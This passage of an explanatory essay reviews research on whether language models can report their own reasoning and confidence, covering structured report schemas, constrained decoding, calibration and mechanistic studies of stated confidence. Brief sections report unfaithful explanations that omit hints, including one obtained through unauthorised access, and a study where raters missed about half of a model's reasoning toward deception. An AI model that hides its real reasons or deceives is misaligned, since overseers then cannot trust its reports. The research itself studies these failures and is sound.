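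But newer models fail on other tasks. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a post on an online forum, describes training Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to solve four tasks without written reasoning. In one task, the model saw a table that assigned numbers to Greek letters and another that assigned colours to numbers. Given two letters, it had to subtract the smaller of their numbers from the larger and name the colour that matched the difference. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed with every example so the model couldn't memorise the answers. The other tasks were chess puzzles, an invented board game and sorting a list in increasing order.

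The models learned to do the tasks, but when asked for their reasons they generally made up wrong ones. They could sometimes state the rule for sorting, but that is the rule most people would guess first. In a variant of the table task where the model had to add the numbers instead of subtracting them, it often stated the rule correctly, but it had done so about as often before it was trained on the task. A correct explanation is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if the model couldn't have guessed it.

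According to the post, the models learned each task so narrowly that they often did worse on slight variations, and long training on chess damaged their ability to explain anything about chess. One commenter expected larger reasoning models to do better.

Other evidence suggests that models can sometimes explain their behaviour accurately. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reviews work in which models trained to behave in a particular way could sometimes, but not reliably, describe that behaviour without having been taught to. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for classification rules. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested rule learning with text games and found that models that stated the rules more accurately also tended to play more efficiently. The rank correlation was .54 for models and .85 for humans, so a good explanation is a weaker sign of skill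 in a model than in a person.

### Comparing one explanation with another

Two models can give the same reason in different words. For example, one might write "Jupiter rotates in about ten hours" and another "None of the others spins as fast as Jupiter". A program that compares the words would find little in common, so whether the explanations count as a match depends on who judges them.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three judging methods to the 10,276 cases from his hint test. A keyword search found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases without a keyword raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 on its own gave 69.7%. The difference between the last two methods varied with the hint:

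| Hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer expected by the grading software | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. An explanation that mentions the professor and then argues for Saturn on other grounds can pass the keyword search and fail with Claude Sonnet 4. When the hint was the professor's opinion, 883 explanations passed only with keywords and panel, and two passed only with Claude Sonnet 4. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first under keywords and panel and seventh under Claude Sonnet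 4.

These judges had to answer one yes-or-no question about a hint they knew in advance. Matching two open-ended explanations is harder, since the judge must first identify the considerations in each.

Words for uncertainty cause a further problem, because they have no fixed numerical value. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" through "unlikely" and "possible" to "certain". They repeated each request ten times and compared the results with norms for human readers from 20 earlier studies.

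The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between, the models tended to give higher numbers than people. The averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. Some people place this word near zero and others near fifty.

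Asking for a short explanation with the number made most models more consistent across trials, but it also made the models differ more from each other. The prompt used a single template and gave the words no context, but Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign the same expression a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they take to be true.

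A second experiment tested how much information is lost when a model turns a number into words and back. The model received a number, chose a phrase for it, and in a separate request gave a number for that phrase. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error, 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 6.6. Always answering 50 would give an error of about 25, and four of the smaller models did worse. Strong models use these words fairly consistently, but a reader who converts "unlikely" into a number will still often get a different number from the model's.

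### Explanations as predictions

Despite these weaknesses, explanations can help an observer predict what a model will do. Mayne and colleagues tested this with 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made a yes-or-no decision about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained the decision. A separate model, the predictor, then guessed how the first model would decide a similar case that differed in at most two features. The predictor guessed once with the explanation and once without it.

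They measure the benefit as a share of the largest improvement possible, which they call normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is .10 / .30, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, the gain was positive for every model and ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. By subject, it ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. In an initial analysis, Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations improved predictions more when the model's stated confidence was higher.

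Much of this benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, the predictors kept roughly nine tenths of the gain. For Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the substitutes. The remaining advantage appeared in all five families. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to privileged access, meaning that a model can report facts about itself that an outsider with the same text could not. Similarity between models could also explain it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes an earlier study of language judgments in which similarity explained most of an advantage of this kind.

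Some explanations made the predictions worse. In 5.8% to 8.8% of the pairs for six commercial models, and up to 15.1% for the smallest open models, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the experimenters swapped the sexes.

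The gain is an average, and explanations may fail in the cases where an observer most needs them. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave raters the reasoning of a Gemma model up to the point where it revealed its decision, and asked them to predict whether the model would recommend honesty or deception. The raters identified about 97% of the honest cases but only about 53% of the deceptive ones. On a sample with equal numbers of both, these figures imply that a prediction of deception was nearly always right. The danger is that the raters mistook almost half of the deceptive cases for honest ones.

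Written reasoning should be more informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. If a problem has too many steps for the network to complete before it writes the first token, the model has to write down intermediate results, and a reader can check them. If the model could have answered at once, the text may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that had failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answers depended on it. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and for one model in as many as 60%. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. In the board game from the forum post, by contrast, the models could learn to play without written reasoning. When trained to reason before each move, the models learned the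 game, but their reasoning about its rules was incoherent or illegible.

### What a form would change

A form would remove most of the matching problem. A judge wouldn't have to find the consideration, because the field's name identifies it, or decide what "possible" means, because the answer is a number. The numbers may still be wrong, and the same number may be more reliable from one model than from another.

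A form can also keep the model from leaving out a listed factor. For example, the model must complete a required field for whether the professor's opinion affected its answer, but it can do so incorrectly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had models predict whether a hint would change an answer, and concluded that explicit fine-tuning was essential for faithful explanations of this kind. Researchers have also tried to address this problem by training models to confess to shortcomings.

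A yes-or-no field also makes the hint test too easy, because a model that always enters "yes" would acknowledge every hint and score 100%. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a definition that avoids this. Its example inserts the word "secretly" into a sentence about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report. The explanation should mention the word if it changed the model's decision and omit it otherwise. Applying this definition to a form means including cases where the hint made no difference, so that a false "yes" counts as an error.

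A form does worse than prose at revealing factors that nobody listed. A form for explaining loan decisions that only has fields for income, debt and credit history has no place for religion, which a free explanation could have mentioned. Dividing a report into fields also doesn't help a model that can't put its rule into words. Adding a free-text field would keep some of the advantages of prose, but somebody would again have to judge what the model writes there.

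## Designing the report and enforcing its format

A usable form has a fixed list of fields, a set of allowed values for each, and somewhere to put entries that the designer didn't expect. The definition of such a form is called a schema. Here is an invented one for the planet question, filled in with the stated distribution from earlier:

| Field | Allowed values | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| choice | A, B, C, D, other, cannot tell | B |
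| confidence | whole number from 0 to 100, or empty | 60 |
| alternatives | whole number from 0 to 100 for each option not chosen, including "other" | A 10, C 25, D 5, other 0 |
| reasons | one to three of: recall, calculation, elimination, wording, hint, other, cannot tell | recall |
| note | up to 200 characters | (empty) |

The choice field is a closed list, so a program can only test whether two entries are the same. That is enough to compute how often two models agree, or how often one model repeats its own choice. If the options appear in a different order in each run, the program first has to convert each letter back to the planet it stood for.

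Confidence is a number with fixed limits, so a program can subtract it, average it and score it for calibration. The instructions have to define it as the probability that the choice is correct, because a model might otherwise report how often it would give the same answer again. Models tend to use only a few round numbers out of the 101 allowed values.

The alternatives field lets researchers compare whole distributions. Two models may both answer Jupiter with 60% confidence, but one may rank Saturn second and the other Mars. An ordinary schema can't force the confidence values for the answer and its alternatives to add up to 100, so a program has to check the total after the model has finished.

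Reason codes have no order, so a researcher can only count them and measure their overlap, for example by comparing how often two models list "hint". The codes "other" and "cannot tell" should be separate. "Other" means that the model's reason isn't on the list, and the model can describe it in the note. If this code is common, the designer should extend the list. "Cannot tell" means that the model can't report a reason. Without this code, a model that can't put its rule into words has to pick a reason anyway.

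### The order of the fields

A model writes a record from left to right, so each entry can depend on the entries before it but not on those after it. The position of the confidence field therefore changes what it measures:

- Before the choice, it is a forecast of whether the model will answer correctly, since the record doesn't contain an answer yet.
- After the choice, it is a judgment of one particular answer, such as Jupiter.
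- After the choice and the reasons, it is a judgment of the answer together with an argument for it. Writing the argument might expose a mistake, or it might make a wrong answer look well supported.

The example schema puts confidence after the choice but before the reasons, so that the number is a judgment of the answer alone.

The order of the fields also determines whether the reasons can influence the choice. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to join the last letters of several words. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode, which restricts the output to JSON, a text format with named fields. The model put the answer before the reason in every response, so it answered without first working through the letters. It did worse than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. Measuring the effect of moving the confidence field would need a separate experiment.

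Programs that read JSON generally ignore the order of the fields, so the finished record may not show the order in which the model wrote them. Anyone who compares confidence across models should enforce one order and publish it.

### Constrained decoding

A model can ignore instructions about format. Constrained decoding prevents this by barring, at each step, every token that would break the format:

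1. Before the model starts, software turns the schema into rules that determine which tokens may follow any partial record.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, $Z$, as in the earlier calculation for option letters.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the record and returns to step 2.

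Suppose a careless designer offers only Mars (A) and Earth (B) as answers to the planet question. The model gives A a probability of .02 and B .06. The other .92 goes to tokens that the format forbids, such as the start of "Jupiter" or "Neither". $Z$ is .08, so the new probabilities are

$$P_C(\text{A}) = \frac{.02}{.08} = .25, \qquad P_C(\text{B}) = \frac{.06}{.08} = .75.$$

Before the masking, the model gave only 8% of its probability to the permitted answers. The record will probably contain B, and a token score computed after the masking would be .75, which makes the model look fairly decided.

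A low $Z$ can also be harmless. If the .92 had been on openings such as "The", the model might have gone on to name Earth. The new probabilities would be .25 and .75 either way, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

This is why a forced-choice field needs "other" and "cannot tell", and why the prompt should explain them. If "cannot tell" had been one of the forbidden answers, with a probability of .70, allowing it would give it .70 / .78, or .90, and leave B with .08. Software with access to the token probabilities should also save $Z$ for the choice field, so that someone can check the records where it is low.

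*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same and the format permits the correct answer. Masking then divides the probability of each token in that answer by a $Z$ no greater than 1, so the answer's probability rises or stays the same. The form with only Mars and Earth doesn't permit the correct answer, so the chance of getting it drops to zero. A list of reason codes has the same problem if it omits the model's actual reason.

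Masking can also change which of the permitted entries is more likely, because the software masks each token without accounting for how likely the rest of the entry is, as Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax*. Suppose the reasons field permits only "recall" and "wording". The model gives the token "re" a probability of .60, mostly because "re" can begin "reasoning", which isn't permitted, and gives "word" .40. After "re" it gives "call" a probability of .10, and after "word" it gives "ing" .90. Without masking, it would write "recall" 6% of the time and "wording" 36% of the time, which is six times as often. With masking, it still starts with "re" 60% of the time, but "call" is then the only permitted continuation, so it writes "recall" 60% of the time. Some methods correct for this approximately, because an exact correction takes too much computation.

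### Do strict formats make answers worse?

A format could also change the answer that the report describes. Tam and colleagues started a dispute about this in 2024 when they found that stricter formats generally worsened results on reasoning tasks but sometimes improved them on classification. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76.0% right in prose, 74.7% when told only to reply in JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also specified the fields. Specifying the fields cut Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy from 87.0% to 23.4%. However, 60% of its JSON replies to these problems had parsing errors, so malformed records may account for much of that drop.

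*Say What You Mean*, a post by Kurt on the blog of dottxt, which sells software for structured generation, disputed the findings. According to a later post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, the rebuttal showed that the results for Llama 3 8B were mostly due to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model to extract answers. The later post's author finds the rebuttal compelling but, as the title shows, still thinks structured outputs can hurt performance.

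Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic, first with no format, then with a prompt that requested one of four formats, and finally with the same kind of prompt and constrained decoding. The averages were:

| Condition | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | not applicable | 61.5% |
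| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The request probably does this by cutting visible reasoning short. Formatted responses were shorter than prose in 71% of pairs, and right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

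Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt requested a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's math accuracy fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. It did not have this problem with JSON.

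Those XML records passed the format check but had no usable answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the general problem "wrong answer, valid schema". It argues that models with fewer than three billion parameters are particularly at risk because producing the format uses more of their limited capacity.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, keeping the prompt and the required format the same. Constrained decoding matched or improved accuracy. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that excluded impossible answers. For example, when the task was to join the last letters of four names, the answer had to be exactly four letters long.

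Both teams attribute most of the loss in accuracy to the prompt, but they disagree on whether enforcing the format slightly lowers or raises accuracy. This is partly because they scored answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted a right answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it from the required format, which favours enforcement. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from malformed output. Both teams measured the accuracy of answers, and the effect on a confidence or reasons field could be different.

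### Answering first and filling in the form afterwards

If the damage comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, the model can answer freely first and then fill in the form. Lee and colleagues compared this two-step method with producing the format directly in 72 combinations of model, task and format. The two-step method was significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points, but it needs a second call to the model and roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before filling in the form gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but made results significantly worse in 11 combinations.

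A single call can also be enough for both reasoning and formatting. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lets a model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, then restricts its output to the format.

Having the model answer in prose before it fills in the form changes what the report measures, because the model gives its confidence after writing its whole answer and any reasoning. It is therefore rating a finished argument, even if the form puts confidence before reasons. If the prose never mentioned Saturn, the model has to choose a probability for it when filling in the form. The prose and the form may also disagree, so a program should check that they name the same planet.

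To get a self-report, the model that gave the answer should fill in the form in the same conversation, where the network can still use what it computed about the question and the answer. If it sees only the text of the answer in a new conversation, it is in much the same position as a different model reading that text. Nguyen and colleagues used a separate model, Qwen3-32B, to extract the answers in their two-step tests. That works for copying a letter, but a confidence or reason supplied by a second model would be its interpretation of the text rather than a self-report.

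### Reasoning that a program can audit

Some designs between free prose and a short form keep the reasoning but give each step a fixed structure. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to reason in text that looks like Python code. Each step has a name from a short list, such as "evaluate rule", followed by its inputs and outputs. The code can't run, and the inputs and outputs can be any text, so the format suits many kinds of task.

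The model first learned from traces (records of reasoning steps) written by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers and for following the format. In the main test, the model read a patient's notes and calculated a medical score using either a formula or a set of rules. It got 83.6% of the formula tasks and 43.2% of the rule tasks right. A model given the same kind of training with ordinary prose reasoning got 75.9% and 38.4%, so the structure didn't reduce accuracy here.

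The fixed step names allow a program to audit the reasoning. If the model lists five rules but has only four steps that evaluate a rule, it has skipped one. For the rule tasks, three of the audits gave these results:

| Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy after failing | Accuracy after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step that extracts patient data for each rule | 13.2% | .22 | .46 |
| One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | .21 | .47 |
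| Results of the rules added up correctly | 20.3% | .26 | .48 |

A failed audit is thus a useful warning, but a passed audit is weak evidence that the answer is right, since more than half of the answers that passed were wrong. For the formula tasks, checking the arithmetic was almost no help in predicting whether an answer was right. About half of the traces failed, and their accuracy was .84, compared with .83 for those that passed. The benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, while the audit required an exact match.

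Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that needs no handwritten rules. They fitted a statistical model to the sequences of step names and checked whether unusual sequences led to more errors. For the formula tasks, accuracy was .97 in the most typical third of traces and .72 in the least typical third. But when they prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to use the same format for the rule tasks, accuracy was .32 in its most typical traces and .46 in its least typical ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. Typical reasoning may therefore be a poor indicator of accuracy when a model often makes the same mistake.

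*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes a stricter version for computational tasks with known solutions. The instructions define every basic step and how to write it, and a program compares the trace with a correct one. This comparison needs no judge, but it isn't possible for most real questions because they have no single correct sequence of steps.

These audits test whether the written steps are complete and consistent. They could catch a contradiction like the poker-playing model's in the previous section. But a model can reach its answer in some other way and then write a trace that passes the audit, so passing doesn't show that the trace is faithful.

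*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a more general record for AI systems that take actions. Its fields cover the system's claim, the kind of reasoning the claim required, the evidence, the tests and their failures, what is missing, and the verdict. A system that follows the proposal must write this record before it saves a memory or approves a plan. In an invented flood rescue, a model predicts with high confidence that a plan will succeed, but other scores show that the prediction has little support. In the record, the system postpones the decision and requests a drone observation.

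Chang and Chang compare the record to a flight recorder, which makes it possible to investigate a crash but doesn't fly the aircraft. They don't claim that TRACE improves reasoning, and they leave an evaluation of the full system to future work. TRACE's scores measure whether a claim meets a declared policy, so a record could show that a decision had enough evidence without showing what led the model to make it.

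### Does structure give up accuracy for consistency?

Testing whether a structured description is less accurate than prose is easier when there is something to check it against. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did this for *features*, patterns in a network's internal activity that respond to particular kinds of text. Researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate a feature and ask it to describe the feature in prose. *Semantic Regexes* had the model use a small formal language instead.

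The language has three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact piece of text, a lexeme matches any form of a word, and a field matches a category of meaning. The model can combine these elements, make parts optional or limit them to a context. For example, if a feature responds to times such as "3 p.m.", the model can describe it as the field "time" followed by the symbol "p.m."

The structured descriptions scored about as well as the prose ones, although the statistical tests confirmed this only for some of the measures. They were also more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues generated five descriptions of the same feature from different samples of text, pairs written in the formal language were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for two methods that used prose. These figures count only identical wording, so they may understate how often the descriptions agreed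 in meaning.

In a study with 24 AI experts, each participant read a structured or prose description of a feature, then wrote phrases that should activate it and one that should narrowly fail to. Participants did as well or better with the structured description for nine of the 12 features. Irrelevant detail in the prose descriptions sometimes misled them, but the structured descriptions could be too short. One feature responded to days of the week in full sentences. Its structured description mentioned only the days, so many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which barely activated it.

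Structure therefore made feature descriptions more consistent with little apparent loss of accuracy. The same may not be true of self-reports, because researchers can check a feature description directly against the feature's activity, and the model that wrote the descriptions was explaining another network rather than itself.

### Concepts missing from the schema

A schema can only record concepts its designer had. If a model's reason for choosing Jupiter doesn't correspond to any human concept, none of the reason codes will fit, and the note may not help. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this is a general problem because humans and machines have different concepts. They propose inventing words for machine concepts people need to learn and human concepts machines need to learn.

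In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and trained only the numbers that represent it. Each training example used the word to ask for a particular kind of answer, such as a single sentence, and included an answer of that kind. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant.

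To check the model's explanation, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. The table shows how much of the difference between the model's normal answers and the training examples each version reproduced:

| Concept | New word | Long explanation | Best single-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
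| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms worked even though a person would not have understood them. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that stood for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to four. A person who read "lack" in a reasons field would probably misunderstand it, but could learn what it meant to the model by testing how it changed the model's responses.

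The long explanations are less direct evidence of self-knowledge because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini sometimes drew on Gemma's writing style. If Gemma's answers were full of the word "like", Gemini could have included that habit in its summary without Gemma ever describing it.

The method only partly answers the objection. The researchers chose the concepts by choosing the training examples, so the method doesn't find reasons nobody has thought of. In this version the model can read the new words but can't write them, so it couldn't enter one in a form. A designer could instead add a reason code based on the model's explanation of a new word, after checking that the explanation has the same effect as the word.

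## How a stated confidence is produced and how far to trust it

The usual way to get a stated confidence is to ask for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer. Researchers also use other methods:

- The model picks a category such as "Almost certain", which the researchers convert to a number.
- A second request shows the model its own answer and asks how likely it is to be right.
- The model gives its best few guesses, each with a probability.
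- The researchers ask for the number several times and average the replies.

Asking for confidence in a separate request can change its accuracy considerably. When Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash state its confidence along with its answers to trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was .029. When they asked about the same answers in a second request, the ECE was .133, because the model's average confidence was only 77.6% although 90.9% of its answers were right. For Claude Sonnet 5, the ECE rose from .048 to .075. Confidence scores from the second request separated right from wrong answers less well than the original scores for DeepSeek Flash (AUROC .920 against .956), but better for Sonnet 5 (.959 against .937).

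Tian and colleagues made an early case for stated confidence in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). According to Meyer and colleagues, they showed that stated confidence can outperform token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. The token probabilities of such models may have been a weak baseline. Mei, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2026) that training on human feedback harms their calibration because it doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

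The claim doesn't hold in general, as the conflicting comparisons described earlier show. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models without written reasoning on two multiple-choice benchmarks, a format that suits token probabilities. The AUROC was .62 to .80 for token probabilities, .53 to .65 for stated categories and .51 to .68 for stated numbers.

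### Calibration results

The table shows recent results for stated confidence. The Gemma results come from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, the Qwen results from *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), and the rest from Meyer and colleagues.

| Model and format | Task | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
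| Gemma 3 27B, ten categories | Trivia | .12 | .71 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 0 to 9 | Trivia | .17 | .68 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 to 100 | Four text-classification tasks | .235 | .661 |
| DeepSeek Flash, with the answer | Trivia | .029 | .956 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with the answer | Trivia | .048 | .937 |

DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 got more than 90% of their questions right, so they would have had a low ECE even if they had rated every answer highly, and each AUROC is based on only eight or nine errors. The ratings can be poorly calibrated on other tasks. Qwen3-32B's ECE, for example, was slightly worse than the .223 for random numbers, although random numbers were useless for ranking, with an AUROC of .482.

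Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because confident right answers get marked wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their program had marked wrong, and found seven that were right. One of them gave a name as "Hazell" instead of "James Hazell".

They also had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims about people's lives, with a confidence for each. Wikipedia supported or contradicted 88 of them. The average confidence was .919 for the supported claims and .830 for the contradicted ones. Only five were contradicted, so the difference is uncertain. Still, a reader who saw .83 beside a claim would probably not have suspected an error.

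Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models were typically overconfident, and often stated a confidence above 85% in wrong answers. They were well calibrated on two older benchmarks, where they got most questions right, and poorly calibrated on harder ones. The correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across benchmarks ranged from −.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. We would expect this if confidence stayed high however hard the questions were.

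Mei and colleagues varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned, and found that longer reasoning improved calibration only when it also improved accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy hardly rose, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers, because the extra reasoning reinforced the original mistake.

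In a further experiment, a model criticised the reasoning in a new session. In one example, a model had dated an art commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. After listing the flaws in the reasoning, it lowered the confidence to 20%. Prompts that asked for flaws reduced the average ECE, improving calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsening it for Claude. Asking for flaws may also lower confidence in right answers, which would still reduce the ECE of an overconfident model. A ranking measure would be needed to tell whether the criticism lowered confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

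Kumaran reports ranking results for newer reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. Across all his tests, with and without reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from .51 to .77. In the reasoning models, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. Token probabilities are at a disadvantage in these comparisons because the answer token follows written reasoning.

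### Confidence that forms before the request

A model could work out its confidence when it reaches the request for it, by looking back at the question and the answer. Or it could evaluate the answer right after writing it, store the result, and retrieve it on request. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, from Google DeepMind, tests both explanations, mainly on Gemma 3 27B.

The test relies on information moving only from earlier tokens to later ones, through a mechanism called attention. For every token, the network computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and updates it in each of 62 layers. In the main prompt, the question came first, then the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and finally a colon after which the model wrote its rating. The activations at the line break can't contain anything about the instructions, which come later. If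 changing these activations changes the rating, the network had already stored something relevant to confidence there.

The researchers intervened in five ways:

1. They steered the rating. They calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it at the line break, which raised the stated confidence. Adding the opposite lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, it was strongest in layers 30 to 35. At the token right after the line break, steering did nothing.
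2. They hid the answer by replacing the activations of its tokens with averages, which brought confidence down to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, recovered part of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only in later layers.
3. They replaced the activations at the line break with an average over many questions, while leaving the answer intact. This partly disrupted the rating.
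4. They swapped activations at the line break between questions. A confident answer got a lower rating when it received the activations from an unconfident one, and the reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had no such effect, so the activations carried confidence and not just the content of the answer.
5. They blocked attention between chosen tokens. When the final colon couldn't draw on the question or the answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition.

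Blocking the path from the line break to the final colon also had no effect at first. The more than one hundred prompt tokens between them may have passed the information along. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking this path changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the earlier path, from the answer to the line break, changed about 20%, in earlier layers.

Together, these results are good evidence that Gemma forms an evaluation just after the answer and uses it when it states its confidence. They don't show that this is the only route, since about four fifths of ratings were unaffected by the block. The researchers call it the dominant pathway. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics questions, and with ratings from 0 to 100. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the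 written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

The stored evaluation contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence. A linear probe, which is a formula fitted to predict something from activations, explained 38.0% using the layer 40 activations at the line break, so at least 28 percentage points must come from information that the six measures lack. Steering at the token where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token also had no effect on stated confidence.

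However, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. The researchers could also predict confidence from places where intervening had no effect, so the argument for stored confidence depends on the interventions rather than the probe. And the information that stated confidence carries beyond the log-probabilities may be unrelated to correctness. On the same trivia questions, the answer's average log-probability predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC of .75 versus .71).

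### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If a model has an internal signal of confidence, it might also use it to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from March 2026, describes a test of this with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model answered 1,000 four-option questions, then saw them again with a fifth option for abstaining. The researchers modelled the probability of abstaining as

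$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C c+\beta_D d)}},$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence in its original answer and $d$ is a measure of the question's difficulty. As an invented example, ignore difficulty and let $\beta_0$ be 3 and $\beta_C$ be −6. The model then abstains 14% of the time when its confidence is .8, 50% of the time at .5 and 86% of the time at .2. The confidence at which it abstains half the time, here .5, is its implicit threshold.

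Confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as the alternatives the researchers tested, including features of the question's wording and topic. They measured confidence mainly from token probabilities, but stated confidence also improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even though it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma abstained less when steered towards higher confidence and more when steered towards lower confidence. When the researchers told the models to abstain below a given confidence, changing that threshold changed the models' behaviour.

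The steering direction came from differences in token probabilities, so the steering result is evidence that Gemma uses an internal signal of confidence, not that it uses the number it writes down. The original prompt also warned that some questions might have no right answer, although they all had one, so a model might abstain more readily here than in ordinary use.

Kumaran, who also led this study, followed it up in June 2026 by comparing how well stated confidence predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing that it would later have a chance to withdraw. It then saw its answer again and either committed to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or abstained and replied "I don't know." For each measure of confidence, he calculated

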